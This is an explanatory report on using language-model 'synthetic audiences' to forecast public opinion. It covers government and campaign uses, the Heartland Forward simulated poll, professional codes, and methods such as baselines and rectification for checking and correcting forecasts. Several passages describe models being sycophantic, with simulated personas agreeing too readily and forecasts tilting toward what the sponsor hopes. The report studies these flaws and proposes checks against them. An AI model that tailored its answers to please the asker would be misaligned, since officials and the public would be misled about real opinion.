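Warner suggests that the energy department could use synthetic audiences to explore policy ideas and their side effects. He also mentions the Treasury, which cannot test its plans openly because they affect markets. Both are proposals. Government Transformation describes Whitehall as hard to sell to, and Warner blames the procurement process. UKTN's *Former head of the Civil Service joins British AI startup* (2026) reports that Simon Case, who led the Civil Service until 2024, has joined Electric Twin's ethics board. Still, no department appears to have publicly confirmed using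 Electric Twin for a decision.

Warner has also described the method more modestly, telling Silver Bulletin that it "is not a crystal ball" and would probably not beat asking people how they will vote. CMOtech UK describes a validation study of the company's system that likewise presents synthetic audiences as a way to explore ideas before a larger study of real people.

Other reports of use in British government are second-hand. In *It's kind of like magic*, Key (2026) relays a Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters, but mentions no decision based on them. Jon Nash, co-founder of the opinion research company Prime Radiant, told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility.

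Steerpike, The Spectator's gossip columnist, reports that civil servants are testing proposals on AI replicas of their ministers, built from speeches, press releases and social media posts. An official who relied on such a replica would learn which policies might please the minister, but not whether the public would accept them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims more broadly that governments are increasingly using AI to anticipate public reaction, but names no agency that does.

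### What campaigners say

Campaigners were early to try the method. Dominic Cummings, a strategist for the Brexit campaign, was modelling voters with language models by April 2023, according to UnHerd (2023). In Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023), a campaigner describes questioning synthetic swing voters and Trump supporters, and calls their responses "indistinguishable from real people". But a model can produce realistic responses and still be wrong about how many swing voters hold a view.

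In the 2024 British election, the polling company Ipsos followed five AI personas through the campaign. Research Live's *What can AI personas tell us about the UK general election?* reports that all five decided to vote and three chose the candidate who won their constituency, but five personas are far too few to measure accuracy. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that statements from local candidates led four of the five to favour a party they had not previously preferred. This large shift resembles the tendency of simulated people elsewhere to change their beliefs too readily. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for creative work and for making descriptions of voter groups more vivid.

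More recent use is hard to verify. Nash told Key that Prime Radiant was working on tools for a British mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Aaru, a New York company that simulates populations, says clients use its technology to select candidates for office. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns are using synthetic respondents, they are keeping it "incredibly quiet".

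Hagner also described reports that simulated voters in early experiments could not be made as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. His account is anecdotal, but it is consistent with Lyman and colleagues' finding that tuned models express less hostility towards groups. A campaign that relied on such voters could underestimate how well an opponent's attack would work. Another pollster, Natalie Jackson, doubts that models can handle people with mixed views, such as those in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 for both Trump and wider access to abortion.

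In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published by the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter worries most about plausible answers, because nobody thinks to check them. He cites a study in which 48% of the relationships estimated from synthetic answers, such as the link between a trait and an opinion, differed significantly from those in real survey data. Nearly a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that used these reversed relationships to choose an audience could send its message to the people most likely to dislike it.

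### Conditions for a simulated focus group

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance for campaigns, starting with the purpose of the focus group. A party that wants to understand how people form and justify their views in conversation needs real people, whatever the stakes. Simulated participants drift out of character, suppress minority opinions and may agree too readily because of sycophancy, so their discussion can produce a consensus that real voters would not reach.

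Simulation can help the party answer a narrower question, such as which of several messages to develop. The evidence it needs depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong forecast would be.

| Consequence of an error | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to internal learning | Making a rough shortlist of slogans | Chatbot personas, with or without real data |
| Limited and fairly easy to reverse | Drafting answers for canvassers | Personas based on real data, preferably checked with people |
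| Widespread and costly | Buying or targeting advertisements | Simulation calibrated with people, then live groups or experiments before launch |

In one worked example, a party uses simulated swing voters to compare three messages. One message attracts the most interest but raises doubts about credibility, and the party holds three live focus groups before investing further. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli says some decisions are too risky to base on simulation, such as whether to enter an alliance with another party.

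Novelli and colleagues support their proposed conditions with reasoning and published evidence about how simulations fail. Their worked example is invented, and they do not compare campaigns that followed the conditions with campaigns that ignored them.

### Products from polling companies

Established survey companies now sell simulated answers too. YouGov (2026) advertises Parallax, a product in which AI twins answer a client's questions instantly and members of its survey panel check the results within 30 minutes. In 2024, YouGov bought Yabble, a New Zealand company that pioneered synthetic responses. Key also reports that Savanta has launched Virtual Personas, which clients can question one at a time or as a focus group. Silver Bulletin reports that Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing synthetic panels.

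The check in Parallax is a safeguard if clients wait for it. But to judge the twins' first answer, clients would need to know how often the panel overturns it and in which direction, and they cannot learn either from the advertised 30 minutes.

Some companies sell the same technology to advertisers. Digiday's *News UK turns The Times’ first-party data into synthetic audiences for advertisers* describes a News UK tool that feeds data on Times readers into Electric Twin's platform. Advertisers can survey this synthetic audience and test their messages within seconds. An overly positive forecast would make an advertisement look more persuasive than it is, which might suit the publisher selling the space.

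Aaru's public record is mixed. The day before the 2024 presidential election, its model showed Kamala Harris leading in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which Trump won. Since then, Aaru and the consultancy EY have reported two cases in which a simulation matched a real-world benchmark more closely than a survey did. Silver Bulletin points out that neither case involved a prediction made in advance, so the company could have known the right answer before it ran the simulation.

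Buyers may not know that a sample is partly synthetic. Silver Bulletin found that a small pollster, the Public Sentiment Institute, had added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, so the agents made up 23% of the combined sample. If they overstated support for a policy by 20 points, they would raise the published figure by nearly 5 points.

### A poll without people

In March 2026, simulated opinions entered the news as if real people had expressed them. Heartland Forward, an American think tank campaigning to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, had hired Aaru to simulate the public's views on the subject. Its press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) said that "Americans are united" and referred to a poll and its respondents, mentioning simulation only in a note at the end.

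The accompanying summary, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), did explain that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals. It also called the company's data "exceptionally accurate" and claimed that the approach avoids bias, but it gave no exact sample size and no comparison with answers from real people.

On the day of the press release, the news site Axios reported Aaru's "findings" that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without explaining that the people were simulated. Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht pointed out the omission in a New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*. The Axios story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), now ends with an editor's note that it "has been updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", but the text still presents the finding as what a majority of people think.

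Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) repeated another simulated figure, that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue. It attributed the figure to the think tank without mentioning that it was simulated.

The summary also reported only slim majorities trusting physicians (52.6%) and nurses (52.1%). If both figures were 3 points too high, neither would be a majority. An error of that size is less than half the average error of Verasight's most elaborate system.

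However, the documented failure was in disclosure, and a later survey of real people gives no sign that Aaru's forecast of policy support was too high. In July, Kellyanne Conway's polling firm surveyed 1,001 registered voters for the same campaign. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 13 of 15 proposals had at least 80% support. The simulation had put support at 79% for federal funding, 76% for longer Medicaid coverage after birth and 79% for paid maternity leave. The two exercises asked different questions of different populations, so the gap between their results does not show the size or direction of the forecast's error.

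Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, warned Karpas that if political elites learn about opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, they build something artificial into people's sense of reality. A simulated consensus could even become real if it persuades people that everyone else agrees, and a later poll would then make the original forecast look accurate.

### From a rosy forecast to a decision

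A forecast that overstates support for the transport agency's road charge would affect policy only if the agency trusted the figure and acted on it before anyone checked it. Several habits would make this more likely, but public records document only some of them.

The sponsor often supplies the material that the model responds to. Echo's officers paste in their own drafts, and Electric Twin uses its customers' data. A sponsor's information can change even real people's answers. In the July survey, the share of voters who said maternal health needed to improve rose from 77% to 86% after they received facts about the problem. An agency that put a similar briefing into every persona's prompt would be forecasting the opinion of a fully briefed public. No public case shows how much this has distorted a government's forecast.

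The agency might then rerun the simulation until it got a result it liked. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping" and describe it as a temptation, but they give no case of a party doing it with simulations. They cite research suggesting that factions in the UK Labour Party selectively used or leaked findings from human focus groups. Such selection would cost less with simulations.

Suppose a model is unbiased, so its forecasts average 45% when true support is 45%. Changes to the prompt give the forecasts a standard deviation of 3 points, which is within the range that Shor and colleagues measured on an older model. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 5% chance of showing a majority. With ten independent runs, there is a 39% chance that at least one shows a majority, and the highest forecast averages 49.6%. An agency that reported only the highest forecast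 would overstate support by nearly 5 points on average.

The agency might cancel its planned survey after seeing an encouraging figure, though this step is a prediction. Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing, writing for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, expect organisations to hold fewer interviews and focus groups once they know AI can simulate responses. Novelli and colleagues expect the same from parties under electoral pressure, and warn that staff would gradually lose skills such as distinguishing polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Simulation does not always replace surveys of real people, however. Heartland Forward launched its campaign with simulated evidence but commissioned a survey of real voters within four months.

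The same campaign is the closest example of a decision based on a simulation. Two-thirds of the simulated respondents preferred state-based initiatives. The campaign's founder, Olivia Walton, told Axios that a national effort "would be less well received" and that hers was a state roadmap. The simulation may have shaped that strategy, or it may have supported a plan that Heartland Forward had already chosen.

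The agency could also fail to discover its mistake. It would learn a lot from launching the road charge, since residents would protest, drive elsewhere or vote. But if it posted the same leaflet to every home, it would have no comparison group and could not tell whether the leaflet had changed anyone's mind. An overly pessimistic forecast would be even harder to detect, because the agency would abandon the plan without learning whether residents would have accepted it. This step is also an inference, as no agency has published an account of this happening.

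### What users gain

Speed and low cost are the best-supported benefits. GovTech Singapore says that recruiting participants, running focus groups and revising a message can take months, while Echo compared two personas' reactions in one pass. Silver Bulletin is sceptical about the accuracy of simulation but accepts that it is much faster and cheaper than polling.

Echo could plausibly warn officials of objections earlier, but this benefit is less well supported. In a test on a wage scheme, Echo produced sensible questions before publication, and an officer could act on them even if the personas misjudged how many people would ask them. To measure this benefit, GovTech would need to count how many simulated objections also came up in real focus groups, and how many real objections Echo missed.

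Privacy is another attraction. Key notes that British governments often seem to leak Budget plans to see how people react, then appear to reverse policies they never announced, whereas businesses already test confidential ideas on synthetic audiences. But secrecy also removes the easiest check on a forecast, because officials cannot measure the model's error on a plan they cannot show to real people.

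A fair comparison also depends on what officials would do otherwise. Warner told Government Transformation that when he worked on Johnson's green industrial plan, there was no survey data for many questions and no time to collect any. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), a former official recalls four men from the same school producing policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. Even a flawed simulation could help in that kind of meeting by raising an objection nobody there had considered. But an agency that uses one in place of a focus group or survey gives up better evidence to save time.

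No policy is publicly known to have failed because of an overly optimistic synthetic forecast. Showing that one had would require a forecast recorded before the decision, proof that officials relied on it, and a measurement of the real reaction. Few users publish even the forecast, so such a failure could have happened without becoming known. Governments also make costly mistakes without simulations. Gilbert describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014 without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

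## How to validate and correct a synthetic forecast

A transport agency can test a forecasting method on questions whose real answers it knows, then correct its road-charge forecast with a small survey. The tests matter most when the agency cannot survey anyone, because they are then its only guide to the likely error. The correction works even if the model is biased, but it needs real people's answers to the exact question the agency is forecasting.

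### Fix the target and the method

The agency should first write down the decision it has to make and the quantity that decision depends on. The question should be specific enough for a survey to prove the forecast wrong, such as "What share of adult residents will support a $9 daily charge in June?" rather than "How will residents react?" If the agency is deciding whether to call a referendum, it needs the share among people who will vote.

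The agency should also record which result it hopes for and how large an error would change its decision. If it would go ahead with any support above 45% and the forecast is 58%, the error would change the decision only if the forecast overstated support by 13 points or more.

Before seeing any results, the agency should commit to a prompt, a set of personas, an exact model version, a number of runs and a rule for handling unusable answers. That rule can greatly change the measured accuracy. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues asked four models to answer real surveys. When Llama 3.1 8B had to give probabilities on questions about values, 85% of its output was unusable. It predicted 18% of people's answers correctly if the unusable output was ignored, but only 3% if it was counted as wrong. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Reversing the order of the answer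 options changed about 10% of two Claude models' answers to US questions, while sending an identical prompt twice changed only 1–3%.

An update can change a model's answers even when the prompt stays the same. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a model will keep performing as it has, and suggest repeating the same test prompts over time. The agency could rerun a few old test questions on the day it makes the real forecast.

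### Test on unseen questions and keep the sign

The test questions need answers that nobody had published when the model's training ended. They should also be as new and local as the road charge, because accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The agency can add a dozen or more local proposals to a survey it already runs and keep the results private until the model has answered.

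Detecting a tilt takes more than a handful of test questions. Verasight's most elaborate system missed by 6.6 points on average. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 8 points. With 16 independent test questions, the average signed error would have a standard error of 2 points, so only a tilt of about 4 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 2-point tilt would take about 64 questions. Forecasts for related proposals tend to have similar errors, so the agency would need more.

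An overall average can also hide a bias toward one type of policy. If the model overstates support for eight generous policies by 7 points and understates support for eight harsh ones by 7, the average signed error is zero. The agency should therefore label each policy as generous or harsh in advance and report the signed error separately for each type.

Errors within groups need the same treatment. Chen and colleagues found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans and up to 67% among simulated ones. In the cross-cultural survey, real answers on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while simulated answers differed by 74 points.

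Chen and colleagues then tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the group with the strongest view on each question. The model picked the wrong group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the cross-cultural ones. A transport agency that chose where to hold public meetings this way could easily pick the wrong neighbourhoods. Larger models stereotyped people at least as much as smaller ones.

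### Compare the forecast with simple guesses

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is the score a much simpler method would get. For a survey question about the road charge with five possible answers, the baseline could be the score of someone who knows nothing about it and guesses 20% for each answer.

| Answer | Real share | Guess | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 10% | 20% | 10 |
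| Support | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Oppose | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Strongly oppose | 10% | 20% | 10 |

A seller could subtract the guess's mean error of 8 points from 100 and call the guess "92% accurate". Yet the guess has supporters and opponents tied at 40%, when supporters actually lead by 40% to 30%. The seller could likewise call a forecasting system with a mean error of 6 points "94% accurate", although its error is only a quarter smaller than the guess's.

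Stronger baselines use real data. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts each person's answer from the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. They compared it with the four language models on 10 questions from a US survey and 16 from a survey of 63 countries. On the US questions, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly. The best language model matched it, and a standard statistical model reached 62.2%. On the cross-cultural questions, every language model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

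*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored 37 language models on how well their answers reproduced the statistical properties of a real survey. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a statistical method that used only other people's answers and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), conventional statistical models predicted individual answers better than language models did.

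These baselines need earlier answers to the same question, which don't exist for a new road charge. The agency can instead use average support for similar charges in other cities, its own staff's guesses, or a chatbot's direct estimate for the whole population.

A direct estimate can match a survey's totals better than personas do, even though it simulates no one, so a close match is not evidence that simulated people behave like real ones. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) compared the two methods on surveys that asked Americans about their media use and recent life events, and Germans about the most important issues facing their country. Personas that had to choose their answers missed the real totals by 12.4 points on average. Asking the same model, in a single question without personas, what share of the population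 would choose each option missed by 6.3 points and did better in all nine comparisons.

Neither method did well on unpublished results. For three groups of Americans, the better version of the personas was off by 7.65 points, the direct question by 7.47, and repeating the national figures by 7.00. Three groups are too few to rank the methods, but these errors suggest that a good match with published national totals may not extend to a neighbourhood or an age group. Doudkin works for a company with a commercial interest in synthetic panels, and these findings go against that interest.

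### Test the effect of a message separately

The agency needs to test the model's forecasts of a leaflet's effect separately, because Li and Ji found that a model can match people's opinions and still misjudge what changes them. The agency can collect past randomised trials of similar leaflets, have the model forecast their effects, and compare its errors with those from always predicting no effect. If a leaflet adds 1 point of support and the model forecasts 7, predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

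A small survey can correct a forecast of how many people support a policy, but rarely a forecast of how much a leaflet changes that support. If support is near 50% and the survey compares 200 people who received the leaflet with 200 who didn't, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 19,000 people in each group, or fewer if the agency also had earlier answers from the same people to reduce the noise.

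Companies that can observe large numbers of customers have more real data for correcting a forecast. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, simulated how shoppers would respond to new features on fast-delivery options. They used real results from 10% of regions to weight each simulated shopper, then forecast the effect in the remaining regions. They predicted that the share of same-day deliveries would fall by 0.65 percentage points (±0.10). The fall in the full experiment was 0.60 points (±0.08).

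In the same work, estimates of product demand that used uncorrected simulated choices were slightly less accurate than those from a small human sample alone, while estimates that used corrected choices were more accurate. Both results support using simulation to reduce the size of an experiment, not to replace it.

### Checks that need no new survey

The agency can test for sycophancy without surveying anyone, by changing only the asker's stated wish. Suppose the model forecasts 62% support when the asker hopes for approval and 49% when the asker hopes for rejection. The agency should compare that 13-point gap with the gap from harmless changes, such as reordering the answer options, because almost any rewording changes some answers.

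None of the studies described here ran this check on policy forecasts, so the agency would have no typical value to compare its result with. Someone outside the project should write the policy description, because the sponsor's wording could reveal its wishes in every version of the prompt.

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two further checks that need few or no answers from real people. The first is for logical consistency. If 30% of simulated drivers and 60% of simulated non-drivers support the road charge, the forecast for all residents must fall between those figures.

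Neumann and colleagues asked models to rate how much false or doubtful claims on four divisive topics, including abortion and illegal immigration, could harm particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as average people. The average person's rating could plausibly fall between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt.

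The second check compares simulated differences between groups with what experts expect. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless, but should differ on claims about abortion. All three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gender difference even on the harmless claims, and GPT-4 produced no clear difference on abortion. None of the nine models passed the full set of checks. Training the models on a small human sample brought their results closer to what experts expect but did not make them much more logically consistent.

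The task was narrow, and a model that passed might still be inaccurate. But the test costs little to run, and a failure can save the agency the expense of a larger one.

### Rectification

Tests can reveal a bias, and rectification then subtracts it from the forecast.

Suppose the agency creates 10,000 personas that match the city's population, and 62% support the road charge. It then surveys 400 randomly selected residents, of whom 52% support the charge. Finally, it has the model answer as each of those 400 people, using the same prompt as before, and the model predicts 61% support. For the people it can check, the model is 9 points too high, so the agency lowers the citywide forecast by 9 points:

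corrected estimate = model's average for all personas + (real average − model's average for the same real people)

53% = 62% + (52% − 61%)

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains why it works even when the model is biased. Any consistent overstatement appears in both the model's average for the 10,000 personas and its average for the 400 people, so it cancels out.

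The cancellation works only if the two samples represent the same population. If angry motorists are more likely than other residents to answer the survey, the corrected estimate will be biased toward their views. The agency must also finalize its prompt before looking at the 400 answers. Otherwise, it could adjust the prompt until the correction looked small.

Removing the bias can make the estimate less precise. The uncertainty comes from this formula, where N is the number of personas and n the number of real people:

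variance of the estimate = variance of model answers / N + variance of (real − model) / n

The survey now estimates the average gap between each person's answer and the model's prediction of it. If the model predicts individuals poorly, that gap varies more than the real answers do. Suppose the correlation between model and human answers is only 0.38, with support coded as 1 and everything else as 0. The gap has a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the real answers, so the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 4.9 using the 400 people's answers alone. In this example, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 before the model improved precision.

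The remedy is to give the model less weight. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use a version of the formula with a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = λ × 62% + (52% − λ × 61%)

The agency reports the survey result alone when λ is 0, and the 53% from before when λ is 1. The weight that minimises the variance here is about 0.37.

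| Method | Estimated support | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 personas, uncorrected | 62% | 1.0, ignoring bias |
| 400 people alone | 52% | 4.9 |
| Rectification at full weight | 53% | 5.5 |
| Rectification with λ at 0.37 | 52.4% | 4.5 |

The uncorrected forecast is the least reliable, although it looks the most precise. The weighted version is as precise as a survey of about 465 people, so using the model adds as much precision as 65 more interviews would. The range still includes 50%, so the agency cannot be confident that most residents support the charge.

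### How much rectification gains in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on a US diet survey and two Pew questions, using four small models and 100 real answers at a time. Without correction, the synthetic averages missed the real ones by 35–86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. Rectification at full weight cut this error to 7–19%, but lost as much precision as discarding 32–43 of the real answers. With the best weight, the error was about 3–5%, and the models added as much precision as one to seven more real answers. The chosen weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.30, so the estimates came mainly from the human answers.

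Wei and Zhu found similarly modest gains across 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health. The best language-model predictions helped as much as making the surveys 2.6–2.8% larger. At that rate, the agency's 400 interviews would be as informative as about 411. Statistical models trained on real survey answers produced gains of 7–12%.

Language models have an advantage on new questions, when there are no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted individuals' ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 real answers.

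There is no standard number of people to interview. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that the number depends on factors such as the response rate, how much opinions vary and which subgroup matters. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends spending more interviews on the questions where the model is least informative, although a firm cannot know in advance which questions those are.

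Correcting the citywide figure may not correct the figure for every group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. An agency that cares about low-paid drivers needs enough of them in its human sample to check the forecast for that group separately.

A government that has to keep its plan secret can at most correct its forecast by subtracting the average error of forecasts for similar public proposals, but the error for its own plan may be quite different.

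### Changing the model or the way of asking

Other remedies are meant to improve the synthetic answers themselves. The easiest is to ask personas how likely they are to choose each option instead of making them pick. In Doudkin's tests, this reduced the error by 4.5–7.3 points in all eight comparisons where people could choose any number of answers. It helped because forced choices had left out many experiences that real people have. In two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had.

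The method may need a correction when a survey limits the number of choices. On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, two of the three models did worse with probabilities. Their probabilities added up to more than 600%, compared with 192% for the real answers. Scaling the probabilities down to fit the limit fixed the problem.

Fine-tuning, or further training on real answers, can reduce a model's errors substantially. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that trained two models on about 2.9 million responses from social-science studies. The models' prediction errors on new experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. As with Centaur, the gain depends on how closely a new task resembles the training data. In Krsteski and colleagues' tests, models trained on earlier answers from the same surveys were still off by 35% on average before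 rectification, and models trained on other Pew questions were off by 86%, mostly because they failed on the diet survey.

Fine-tuning also requires real answers, and the same answers cannot be reused for rectification because a model will look too accurate on the people it has learned from. With 1,000 answers from the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for rectification.

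Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that simulated people follow their party too closely. Adding life stories to the personas or telling the model to avoid stereotypes weakened this pattern, but largely by making the answers more random. When the researchers asked one model's personas the same questions twice, the answers were only 33–59% as consistent as those of real people asked ten days apart. A forecaster tracking opinion of the road charge could mistake that randomness for residents changing their minds.

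Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and particular disagreements with its party. At a realistic level of consistency, these personas reproduced the links between people's opinions better than all the alternatives tested. But the method also adjusts the answers to match real totals for each question, and an agency won't have those totals for a policy that hasn't been polled. The gains were only partial for GPT-6.1 Sol, the one leading commercial model in the study.

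Switching to a base model would be the most direct remedy if preference tuning caused the errors. But the laboratory comparisons found gains only on some tasks, and none tested whether switching removes a bias in a sponsor's favour. Rectification removes the average error whether it came from tuning, old training text or a poor prompt.

### What professional bodies require

Professional rules mostly govern what researchers disclose, not how accurate a forecast must be. AAPOR members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026. Under the amended code, AI-generated responses do not count as research participants, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists both provisions as new.

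When researchers release results to the public or a client, the code requires them to explain how they generated any AI responses, what else they used AI for, and how people checked its output. If they don't know whether anyone checked it, they must say so. They must also give the number of human responses and make clear when a sample mixes people and AI. The Public Sentiment Institute, for example, would have to disclose the AI agents in its sample. Heartland Forward's press release came out three months before the amendment, but its use of the word "poll" would conflict with the new wording.

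AAPOR expects all opinion researchers, including nonmembers, to follow its code. But the code sets no limit on error and leaves best practice in research design to separate guidance. A company could disclose everything the code requires and still sell a forecast that overstates support by 20 points. In a report for AAPOR, Rothschild and colleagues warn of serious risks when researchers use synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. They recommend including at least some real people whenever synthetic respondents replace human ones.

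Market-research bodies have similar rules. *Code in Action*, from the US trade group Insights Association, tells researchers to disclose synthetic participants fully to buyers and not to present synthetic data as equivalent to human answers without appropriate validation. In 2025, ESOMAR, an international industry association, revised the code it shares with the International Chamber of Commerce. According to Kalkine Media's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code*, the revision defines responsibilities for synthetic data and personas and emphasises transparency and human oversight. Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025) adds that ESOMAR has published questions for buyers to ask sellers of synthetic data. ESOMAR also sponsored an AI update to ISO 20252, the international standard for market and opinion research, and expected the update in May 2026.

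The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, is working on how to measure accuracy. Its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, as described by eWEEK, tests whether a model can predict the full range of a group's opinions, including minority views. The model receives the group's demographics and its answers to earlier questions, then forecasts how its members will divide on a new question. Evaluators compare this forecast with the group's real answers, which come from the project's surveys and discussions about AI.

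The framework can show which populations a model represents badly, but it does not define an acceptable level of error. An agency has to set that limit itself, and should do so before it sees the score. A 5-point error might be acceptable for choosing which leaflets to test, but not for predicting a close referendum.
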